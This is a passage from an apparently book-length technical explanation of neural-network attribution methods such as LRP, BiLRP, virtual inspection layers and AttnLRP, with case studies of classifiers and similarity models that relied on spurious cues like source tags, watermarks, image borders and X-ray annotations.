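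The most direct method is *occlusion*, which means removing a feature, running the network again and measuring how far the score falls. The score of 5 falls to 1 without the watermark and to 4 without the shape, so occlusion again assigns 4 to the watermark and 1 to the shape. But a VGG-16 input image has 50,176 pixels, and each would need its own run. Researchers therefore tend to cover whole patches, which makes the heatmap coarse, and the grey square covering a patch may affect the network in ways unrelated to what it hides.

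Occlusion can also miss a task-irrelevant cue when another feature is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a network outputs 1 if it detects the shape, the watermark or both, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each a relevance of zero. Shapley values avoid this by averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of present and absent features, and would give each feature 0.5 here. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of features that in practice one can only try a sample.

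A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the network on inputs close to a given one. The best-known surrogate method, LIME, runs the network on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the results and reads the relevance of each feature from the model's weights. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a model available only through a company's interface. However, the explanation is only as accurate as the surrogate's match to the network, and the method cannot trace relevance through the network's hidden layers.

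### Why similarity needs pairs of features

A similarity score belongs to two inputs at once. Suppose a network turns two scanned pages into the representations (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), where the first two entries stand for different kinds of content and the third for a printed page border. The dot product is

$$1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 3 = 9$$

Both lists have a length of $\sqrt{10}$, so the cosine is 9/10, or 0.9. The pages share no content, and the 9 in the numerator comes entirely from the border.

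The content of the first page contributes nothing here because the second page has a zero in that position. If the first page were compared with (1, 0, 0) instead, its content would account for the whole score and its border for none. So the relevance of a feature on the first page to similarity depends on the other page. It also helps to know which part of one page matched which part of the other, and two separate heatmaps would not show that.

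Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP to divide a similarity score among pairs of features, one from each input. It relies on the fact that a dot product is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in either list while the other stays the same. If the network were a single linear layer with weights $W$, one could simply multiply out the dot product:

$$s(x, x') = \sum_{i,i'} \Big(\sum_m W_{mi} W_{mi'}\Big)\, x_i \, x'_{i'}$$

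Each pair of features, $i$ from one input and $i'$ from the other, has its own term, which is the pair's relevance.

A deep network is not linear, so BiLRP does this one layer at a time. At the top, position $m$ of one representation meets only position $m$ of the other, and this pair gets a relevance of $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$. All other pairs get zero. Relevance then passes from pairs of neurons $(k, k')$ to pairs $(j, j')$ in the layer below. With $\rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+$, the rule is

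$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j \, a_{j'} \, \rho(w_{jk}) \, \rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{j,j'} a_j \, a_{j'} \, \rho(w_{jk}) \, \rho(w_{j'k'})} \, R_{kk'}$$

A pair of neurons is relevant only if both are active and some relevant pair in the layer above responds to both. Eberle and colleagues derived the rule from a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by a constant, terms for single variables and terms for pairs. They chose a reference point where the neurons $k$ and $k'$ are both about to switch off. The constant and the single-variable terms are zero there, so only the terms for pairs remain.

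Applied directly, this rule is hopeless for large networks, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. But the denominator is a sum over $j$ multiplied by a sum over $j'$, so the fraction splits into one factor for each input. Each factor is the gamma rule of ordinary LRP. One can therefore run LRP separately on each of the $h$ numbers in each representation and combine the results at the end:

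$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i^{(m)}(x) \; R_{i'}^{(m)}(x')$$

Here $R_i^{(m)}(x)$ is the relevance of feature $i$ to the $m$-th number in the representation of $x$. The result is the same as the pairwise rule's. If the biases are zero, the relevance scores of all the pairs add up to the similarity score.

The small network from before can serve as an example, with $(h_1, h_2)$ as its representation. The input with shape 1 and watermark 2 has the representation (2, 3), and a second input with no shape and watermark 2 has (1, 3), so their dot product is 2 + 9 = 11. For $h_1$, LRP assigns 1 each to the first input's shape and watermark, and 1 to the second input's watermark. Multiplying these across the two inputs gives 1 unit for the pair of watermarks and 1 unit for the first input's shape paired with the second input's watermark. For $h_2$, LRP assigns 3 to each watermark, which adds 9 units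 to their pair. The two watermarks therefore account for 10 of the 11 units. The last unit comes from matching a shape with a watermark, which happens only because $h_1$ does not distinguish between them.

For VGG-16 and images of 128 by 128 pixels, the representation that Eberle and colleagues examined has 512 maps of 4 by 4 positions, or 8,192 numbers, so BiLRP would need 16,384 LRP runs for each pair of images. They cut this to 200 runs by adding a layer that randomly projects the representation onto 100 dimensions, and they found the explanations detailed enough. BiLRP then explains the dot product of the projected representations, which only approximates the original dot product.

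The output is still unwieldy because two such images have about 268 million pairs of pixels. The researchers therefore added up the relevance within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and drew lines between the blocks that matched most strongly. Because the drawing leaves out weak pairs, a similarity that rests on very many weak matches can be almost invisible in it, and the sums are then a safer guide.

*Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) instead looks for features that match between two images in an intermediate layer of the network, then uses LRP to trace those features back to pixels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to show that some pretrained models rate images as similar because of captions and logos.

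### A test with known answers

To test whether BiLRP gives correct explanations, Eberle and colleagues used a similarity score whose true explanation they knew. They wrote a program that takes two random sequences of six digits and counts the matches between them. If the score is 2, the explanation is the two matching pairs of digits. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the program's scores. They represented each digit as a list of ten numbers, and made the lists for different digits overlap so the task would be harder. After 10,000 training steps the mean squared error was about 0.001, so the network had in effect learned to count matches.

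The researchers compared BiLRP with three simpler methods. Saliency multiplies the two input values and squares the result, without using the network. Curvature uses the squared second derivative of the score, which measures how strongly the network responds to two inputs jointly. Hessian × Product multiplies this second derivative, unsquared, by both input values. It is the counterpart of gradient times input for pairs, and BiLRP reduces to it when $\gamma$ is zero.

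For each method, the researchers calculated the cosine between its explanation and the true matches and averaged it over many examples. Saliency and curvature did poorly. Saliency could not distinguish matching digits from other pairs, as expected of a method that ignores the network. Hessian × Product did much better but gave some pairs negative relevance for no good reason. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ removed most of these errors and came closest to the true matches.

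This is good evidence that BiLRP can recover the right pairs. Its advantage over Hessian × Product is less certain to carry over to real similarity models, because the best $\gamma$ was small but not zero, and finding it requires the true matches, which nobody has for those models. But the test network had only two hidden layers below its representation. Gradients get noisier with depth, so Hessian × Product should do worse in a network like VGG-16, and the gamma rule may help more there.

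### Relevance by frequency and by concept

A heatmap helps only if its features mean something to a person. In a sound recording, each input is the air pressure at one instant, and a listener learns very little from a list of important instants. A heatmap of an image is just as hard to interpret if the model responds to fine grain spread over the whole picture.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues solved this in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) by adding two steps in front of a trained network. The first converts the input into frequencies, and the second converts it back. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the network gives the same scores and needs no retraining. LRP can then trace a score one step further back than the original input, to the frequencies. Because the conversion is linear, the basic rule applies to it, and the total relevance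 stays the same.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. Let their values be 3 and 1, and let a network compute the first minus the second, which gives 2. LRP assigns 3 to the first pixel and −1 to the second. One can also describe the pixels by their average, 2, and their deviation from it, 1, since 3 = 2 + 1 and 1 = 2 − 1. Passing the relevance back to this description gives

$$R_{\text{average}} = \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 3 + \tfrac{2}{1} \cdot (-1) = 0 \qquad\qquad R_{\text{deviation}} = \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 3 + \tfrac{-1}{1} \cdot (-1) = 2$$

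The whole score comes from the contrast between the two pixels and none from their brightness, which matches what the network computes. This is not obvious from the heatmap of the two pixels.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on artificial signals, where a network had to detect which of four frequencies were present. The correct frequencies received 94% of the positive relevance, or 80% when the signals were very noisy. With a method based on the gradient alone, they received 51% and 46%. Integrated gradients and gradient times input matched LRP exactly when they used the same virtual layer, because the network was almost linear. The result therefore supports using the virtual layer more than it supports choosing LRP over the other methods.

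In another experiment, the researchers planted a cue in recordings of spoken digits by adding noise to every zero. A network trained on these recordings was about 94% accurate, as was one trained on clean recordings, but it classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero whatever the speaker had said. In the ordinary heatmap, the only hint of this was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. Analyzing relevance by frequency clearly showed that the network trained on clean recordings relied on the pitch of the voice and its overtones, while the other relied on frequencies below 50 hertz, where there was only noise.

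Kauffmann and colleagues extended virtual layers to images and to anomaly scores. Their detector compares a new image $x$ with photographs of faultless products, and its anomaly score is roughly the squared distance to the nearest ones. LRP first divides the score among these photographs, with most of it going to the closest. To divide the distance to one photograph $u$ further, the researchers used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from coarse to fine:

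$$\lVert x - u \rVert^2 = \sum_i \sum_k (x-u)_i \,(v_k)_i \,\big(v_k^\top (x-u)\big)$$

Each term belongs to one pixel $i$ and one pattern $k$. Summing over the patterns gives an ordinary heatmap, and summing over the pixels shows how much of the anomaly score comes from coarse structure and how much from fine grain.

A virtual layer can also go in the middle of a network. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, used one to split a heatmap by concept. They looked for groups of directions in a layer's activity that carry a lot of relevance, with each group responding to something different. For a photograph that VGG-16 classified as "basketball", this produced four heatmaps, one each for the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. The method does not name the concepts, so a person has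 to decide what each heatmap shows.

*Time series saliency maps* (2025) showed that computing integrated gradients directly on frequencies is equivalent to adding a virtual layer to ordinary integrated gradients. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes alternatives that hide parts of the frequency spectrum and observe the effect. One, FreqRISE, works with any model but needs many runs and often gives noisy results. Another, FLEXtime, learns which frequency bands to keep but cannot show when in the recording they mattered.

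### Transformers and language models

Language models and many newer image models are *transformers*, and the rules above do not cover all of their parts. A transformer processes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an *attention* layer calculates weights for the other tokens, multiplies each one's list of numbers, called its *values*, by its weight, and adds up the results. Both the weights and the values depend on the input. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2, and the rule of proportional shares does not determine how to divide that 2 between the weight and the value.

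In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that gradients often fail to identify the important inputs of a transformer. They traced this mainly to attention and to layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers by their spread. Their version of LRP treats the attention weights and the spread as constants. In the example, the value therefore gets all 2 units of relevance, and the explanation omits why the model attended to that token.

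AttnLRP, the method developed by Achtibat and colleagues, includes those reasons. It gives the attention weight and the value 1 unit each, then passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the tokens that determined it. This takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. But Arras, Puri and colleagues point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that the softmax step does not conserve relevance. A softmax outputs positive numbers even if all its inputs are zero, so it behaves as though it had a built-in bias.

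Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors can also produce different explanations for networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 of the 24 units of relevance, and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

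You et al. compared both versions of LRP with occlusion of single tokens, using the language model BERT on film reviews. The version with constant attention weights agreed better with occlusion than AttnLRP did, especially in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that delete or insert many tokens in order of relevance. Occlusion is not a perfect standard either. In the example with three numbers, removing any one of them lowers the result by 24, so the occlusion scores add up to 72 even though the result is only 24. Which version is better therefore depends partly on what one wants a relevance score to predict.

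Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that all earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored the information the models receive about each token's position. This broke conservation and lost any relevance that belonged to word order. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses a more practical problem, which is that every new architecture seemed to need new rules. It defines rules for the basic operations from which software assembles every network, such as addition and multiplication, so that LRP can trace relevance through any calculation a model performs.

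Some of the strongest evidence for LRP in language models comes from a comparison with direct interventions. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on one prompt, replace one component's output with its output on a different prompt, and measure how the answer changes. This shows what the component does, but it takes a separate run for every component. A common shortcut estimates the effect from gradients, and *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces those gradients with coefficients from LRP.

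The comparison used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates had almost no correlation with the measured effects (0.006), while the LRP estimates had a correlation of 0.956. LRP also did better across the other models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters, though not always by as much. All the prompts followed a few fixed templates, and the models are small by current standards. Even so, the agreement is hard to dismiss because the measured effects do not depend on LRP.

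Researchers now also use relevance scores in other methods. *CRANE* (2026) uses LRP to estimate how much single neurons in multilingual models contribute to output in a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP to models that process both images and text. It calculates each token's relevance while the model is running and uses the scores to reduce hallucinations. With this method, a mistake in the propagation rules would affect the model's output as well as people's understanding of the model.

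## Classifiers that gave the right answer for the wrong reason

The best-known result of relevance analysis is that one classifier recognised horses by a source tag. Another classifier, which relied on the horses themselves, recognised them about equally well.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC photographs. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes many small patches of an image by their edges and summarises them in a long list of numbers, once for the whole image and once for each of seven parts. A separate linear formula for each class then turns the list into a score.

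The researchers measured both classifiers by *average precision*. To calculate it for a class, they ranked all the test images by their score for that class and measured how close to the top the images that really show the class appeared. Average precision is 100% if all of those images come first.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Cat | 59.9% | 81.1% |
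| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Cow | 47.6% | 61.1% |
| Dog | 42.3% | 76.2% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The difference for horses was not statistically significant, and both classifiers recognised horses with high confidence. In the deep network's heatmap, the relevance lay on the horse and its rider, but in the other classifier's heatmap, most of it lay on a tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. According to Samek and Müller, neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its participants had noticed the tags in many years.

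To check the heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher-vector classifier classified the picture as a horse only after they pasted in the tag.

The results on the whole test set support the same conclusion as the few edited pictures, which could have been lucky choices. The Fisher-vector classifier found a much larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

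The tag cannot explain the whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Many of those showed riding competitions, where the Fisher-vector classifier used the hurdles. It recognised boats by the water below them, and a boat that hid some of the water counted against the label "boat". It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

The researchers also measured how much each classifier depended on surroundings in general. PASCAL VOC comes with a box drawn around every object, so they could compute

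$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance outside the box}}{\text{average positive relevance inside the box}}$$

The deep network had a much lower $\mu$ for most classes. The exceptions were indoor objects such as chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear in the same photographs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues think the Fisher-vector classifier was prone to this because it describes each part of the image separately, so it can put a large weight on one pattern in one corner. The deep network had already learned about zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet, so the tag was less useful to it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

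In hindsight, the scores contain a small hint. The Fisher-vector classifier was only one point behind on horses, but between 13 and 34 points behind on the other four animals in the table. Only a very suspicious reader would have seen a problem there, because people comparing two models naturally look at the classes where the scores differ most, which would have led them to birds, dogs and sheep.

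### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Finding the tag depended on someone looking at the right heatmap, and people can't carefully inspect thousands of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that someone needs to inspect only a few from each.

SpRAy first computes a heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks them all to the same size, here 20 by 20 squares. It then links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, let $W$ be the table of these numbers, and let $D$ be a table with each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The next step uses the *graph Laplacian*

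$$L = D - W$$

Each row of $L$ sums to zero. If the heatmaps fall into separate groups with no links between them, a vector with 1 for every heatmap in one group and 0 for all the others gives zero when multiplied by $L$. This makes it an *eigenvector* of $L$ with an *eigenvalue* of zero. $L$ has exactly one independent eigenvector of this kind per group, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups.

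Take four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely fully separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still shows that there are two groups. SpRAy detects this jump, the *eigengap*, and then uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group. The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

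For the Fisher-vector classifier and the class "horse", SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it lay on the tag. One of these groups contained upright photographs and the other wide ones, presumably because the tag ends up in a different place when the two formats are shrunk to the same square. The deep network's heatmaps did not form separate groups like these. The photographs themselves didn't either, so someone who sorted them by appearance would probably have missed the tag.

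SpRAy cannot determine whether a group is a problem, so a person still has to look at the heatmaps and recognise that the tag has nothing to do with horses.

### Blue strips around the aeroplanes

The deep network also had a fault. When the researchers applied SpRAy to all 20 classes, the network's heatmaps for "aeroplane" split into unusually distinct groups. In one small group, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the images.

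The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had shrunk each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this produces smooth blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for every class by eye and had not noticed this.

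They tested the suspicion by making the photographs square in other ways. Mirroring the image at its border, cropping it, and filling the strips with a random colour or random noise all lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it most and sky-blue strips lowered it least, though sky blue slightly raised the score for two example photographs.

The strips were only a supporting cue, since most of the relevance for this class lay on the aeroplanes. "Aeroplane" was the network's second-best class, with an average precision of 88.1%, so its score gave no reason to check what it relied on. The researchers had added the strips to the original photographs through a common method of preparing images.

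### Chinese watermarks on cartons

ImageNet contains a cue much like the horse tag. Many of its pictures of cardboard boxes have watermarks in Chinese characters, and VGG-16 uses them to recognise the class "carton". Researchers already knew this when Chormai and colleagues used it to test their method for splitting a heatmap by concept.

The researchers divided the network's activity for "carton" into four subspaces. In example images with a clear watermark, one subspace's heatmap highlighted the watermark's characters. The researchers then used the AUROC to measure how well relevance in this subspace separated images with the Clever Hans effect from the rest. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the effect gets a higher value than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The subspace reached 0.909, while the best of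 four SpRAy clusters reached 0.842.

The comparison covers a single cue that the researchers knew in advance, so it is weak evidence about which method is better at finding unknown cues. Still, SpRAy should have more trouble with a watermark that appears in a different place in each picture, because it compares heatmaps position by position, while a subspace responds to the characters wherever they are.

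Chormai and colleagues also measured how much the watermark can reduce accuracy. VGG-16 was about 82% accurate on validation images of cartons and of four classes it tends to confuse with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. When they added a watermark to a quarter of the images that did not show cartons, accuracy fell to 76%.

With classes of equal size, only a fifth of the images received a watermark, so a loss of six points means that roughly three in ten of those became errors. The original score of 82% did not reveal this.

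### The outline of the brain

In medicine, the cue and the disease can be harder to tell apart. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from a widely used American collection. No person's scans appeared in both the training and test data.

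Before training, researchers often use software to remove everything but the brain from a scan. This step, called *skull-stripping*, raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. It also surrounds the brain with a sharp artificial edge. To test whether the networks needed anything inside that edge, Tinauer and colleagues converted the scans to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds and trained new networks on them.

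| Scan | With skull | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

At the low threshold, a skull-stripped scan is little more than a silhouette of the brain, yet a network trained on these silhouettes was still right 78.1% of the time. The small differences in the right-hand column mean little, because each test set contained only about 54 people and accuracy varied by about four points between training runs. The abstract describes accuracy as stable however the scans were prepared, but the table supports this only for skull-stripped scans.

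High accuracy on silhouettes proves that the outline is enough for a good classifier, but not that the network trained on complete brains used the outline. The heatmaps give some evidence that it did. LRP placed most of that network's relevance along the edge of the brain, and the network's heatmaps had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the network trained on silhouettes, compared with 0.13 for the network trained on scans that included the skull.

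This is less clearly a Clever Hans effect than the horse example was. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume as a sign of it, so the outline carries real information about the illness. Tinauer and colleagues call the outline a shortcut because skull-stripping made it so prominent that the networks needed little information from the finer changes in the tissue. This matters for early detection because the damage begins decades before the symptoms, and a network that mostly measures shrinkage would add little to existing methods.

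Accuracy was misleading here, because anyone who used it to choose between the two kinds of scan would have picked the one with the artificial edge. Tinauer and colleagues suggest using scans that measure physical properties of the tissue instead. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied this idea to maps of one such property, R2\*, and sorted the resulting LRP heatmaps by spectral clustering, as SpRAy does.

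### Chest X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could recognise the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system to see what it had learned.

They started with the kind of data those groups had used. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from an online collection, largely assembled from figures in scientific papers. The 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even in the lettering, therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The researchers also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer, with both kinds of X-ray from the Valencia region of Spain.

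DeGrave and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. They didn't use accuracy because COVID-19 cases were so rare that a model that always answered "no" would be right 99.6% of the time on the first dataset. When they tested networks on new X-rays from the same sources as the training data, the AUROC was 0.992 for one dataset and 0.995 for the other. When they tested each network on the other dataset, the scores fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Both networks, including the one trained on the Spanish data, lost roughly half of their advantage over chance.

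A drop like this can have causes other than reliance on the wrong features, and the researchers checked some of them. They tried simpler models in case complexity was the problem, but these did no better on the other dataset. X-rays from published papers might also show unusually clear cases, so the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained.

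They then made heatmaps with a variant of integrated gradients that uses many reference images instead of one. Some of the relevance was on the lungs, where it should be, but much of it was on the image corners, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between sources.

To test the letters' effect, they swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The table gives the network's logit and the corresponding probability of COVID-19 before and after the swap.

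| X-ray | Original letters | Exchanged letters |
|---|---|---|
| Patient without COVID-19 | −13.86 (about one in a million) | −0.01 (50%) |
| Patient with COVID-19 | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.8%) |

As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the first logit more than the letters did, and none lowered the second as much. This is strong evidence for these two images, but one pair is not enough to estimate how large the effect usually is.

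The network gave the healthy patient odds of a million to one against the disease, and exchanging a few letters made the odds about even. For the COVID-19 patient, the exchange cut the logit by more than half, but the confidence fell by only about one percentage point because the softmax is nearly flat at such high values.

DeGrave and colleagues also looked for differences that the heatmaps might have missed. They trained a generative network to alter X-rays without COVID-19 until they looked like X-rays from the COVID-19 collection, and vice versa. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, so networks can learn such signs from these data. But it also added or removed letters and changed the brightness at the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

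A test at another hospital would have revealed part of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. The position of the patient's shoulders also affected the networks' answers, and it differed between patients with and without COVID-19 in much the same way in both datasets. Such a cue still works on the new data, so it makes the test result look better than it should. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That seems broadly right, although they could not measure the share exactly.

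*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It runs detectors for particular image properties on a collection and checks whether they can separate the COVID-19 X-rays from the others. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular collection put together by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had also used one of those three, a Spanish collection, and their networks still failed to transfer, so a collection that passes a test for two cues can still contain others.

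These networks probably harmed few patients. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The harm was mainly wasted effort. A review one year into the pandemic found hardly any radiology models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

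### Ink on the skin

The ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles can cause false alarms. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier melanoma classifier that rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there were markings next to them. With the markings, its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly recognised as harmless, fell significantly. Overall accuracy can hide this error if most of the ink in the test photographs surrounds real melanomas.

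The same paper kept photographs with surgical markings in its own data. It describes the risk as small because every picture showed a melanoma that needed removal, so ink could not separate melanomas from harmless moles. But its network had to separate invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of skin. The paper acknowledges that doctors might be more likely to outline the thicker, more suspicious melanomas, in which case the ink would again predict the answer.

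### Cues that are not in pictures

These faults are easy to see in image classifiers, because anyone can recognise a tag or a letter in a heatmap, but models that use other kinds of data have them too. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model that predicted sheet metal quality from sensor readings. It relied on production speed, although quality depended on the forces applied to the metal. Some sentiment classifiers have relied on how often common words such as "the" and "of" occur.

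Large language models can also base answers on unwanted associations in their training data, as in the experiment with names from Wikipedia articles.

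## High similarity and anomaly scores that rest on irrelevant features

Anyone can see that a classifier is wrong when it labels a shipwreck "aeroplane". Similarity and anomaly scores are harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what the correct score for two photographs would be. Two inputs that belong together can get a high score for a different reason, so the score can't be trusted just because they belong together, which is what people usually check.

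### What VGG-16 matched

Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP, which divides a similarity score among pairs of image regions, to examine VGG-16's similarity scores for photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the collection with the horse tags. For some pairs of photographs, relevant features contributed to the score, such as the eyes of two different birds and the fronts of two aeroplanes.

Other matches were stranger. In one pair, the network matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In another, the similarity score came from a small white calf at the right of one photograph, rather than from the two large animals that a person would expect to account for it. In a cluttered pair with a cat in each picture, the network did not match the cats at all.

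These are a few selected pairs, so they don't show how often such matches occur. A muzzle and a sheep's head are both animal faces, so that match could be acceptable in a search engine for farm animals. The match involving the calf is more worrying, because a user who saw only the score would think that the network had compared the large animals.

A misleading match can also distort a measurement of the network itself. Engineers often want a representation that changes little when an object moves or turns, a property called *invariance*. Eberle and colleagues measured it on sports videos, in which people move a little from one frame to the next:

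$$\text{Inv} = \frac{\text{average similarity of nearby frames from the same video}}{\text{average similarity of all pairs of frames}}$$

Nearby frames were at most five frames apart. Without the denominator, a network that gave every pair of images the same high score would look perfectly invariant.

The researchers calculated this ratio at five depths of VGG-16. In a separate experiment, they trained simple classifiers on the representations at those depths to identify 605 people from photographs of their faces.

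| Representation taken after | Invariance on sports videos | Faces identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 2.30 | 45% |
| Layer 10 | 2.31 | 57% |
| Layer 17 | 2.43 | 62% |
| Layer 24 | 2.87 | 54% |
| Layer 31 | 4.00 | 19% |

Layer 31 is the last layer before the classifying layers; the numbering counts every small processing step. It has by far the highest invariance, so one might naturally conclude that the network gradually learns to follow a moving body.

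BiLRP supported that conclusion for a diver turning in the air, whose body parts matched from frame to frame. In a video of a corner kick, however, a sizeable part of the similarity came from the stationary corner flag, and in a video of a golfer, it came from a small red object in the grass. A representation that responded only to the flag, and not to the player, would still score well on the corner kick. Eberle and colleagues did not recalculate the ratio without such objects, so the 4.00 is probably too high, though by an unknown amount.

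VGG-16 also rated two pairs of illustrations from old astronomy books as very similar. In each pair, one picture was essentially a rotated version of the other. Most of the similarity came from parts that the rotation had left in place, at the centre of the picture in one pair and at the border in the other.

The face experiment shows why it is useful to look at the explanation before choosing a representation. At layer 31, the similarity of two faces came from the eyes or the nose alone, while at layer 17 it came from much more of the face. This made Eberle and colleagues suspect that the last layer had discarded too much, and the drop from 62% to 19% confirmed it.

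### X-rays matched by their annotations

VGG-16 was a convenient test case. Kauffmann and colleagues turned to pretrained models that other people build on. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study in March 2025, and the 2024 preprint gives detailed results.

One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the early months of the pandemic, when X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, the researchers combined 2,597 pre-pandemic X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from an online collection that drew on many sources. All the COVID-19 cases came from the online collection, but so did 193 X-rays of patients without the disease. Those 193 can show whether a classifier recognises COVID-19 or only the collection.

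The researchers fed the X-rays through PubMedCLIP and trained a linear classifier on the representations. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients with the disease and its accuracy on patients without it.

| Test X-rays | Balanced accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All: 70 with COVID-19, 70 without | 88.6% | 14% |
| Online collection: 70 with, 25 without | 75.2% | 40% |
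| NIH: 45 without | 100% | 0% |

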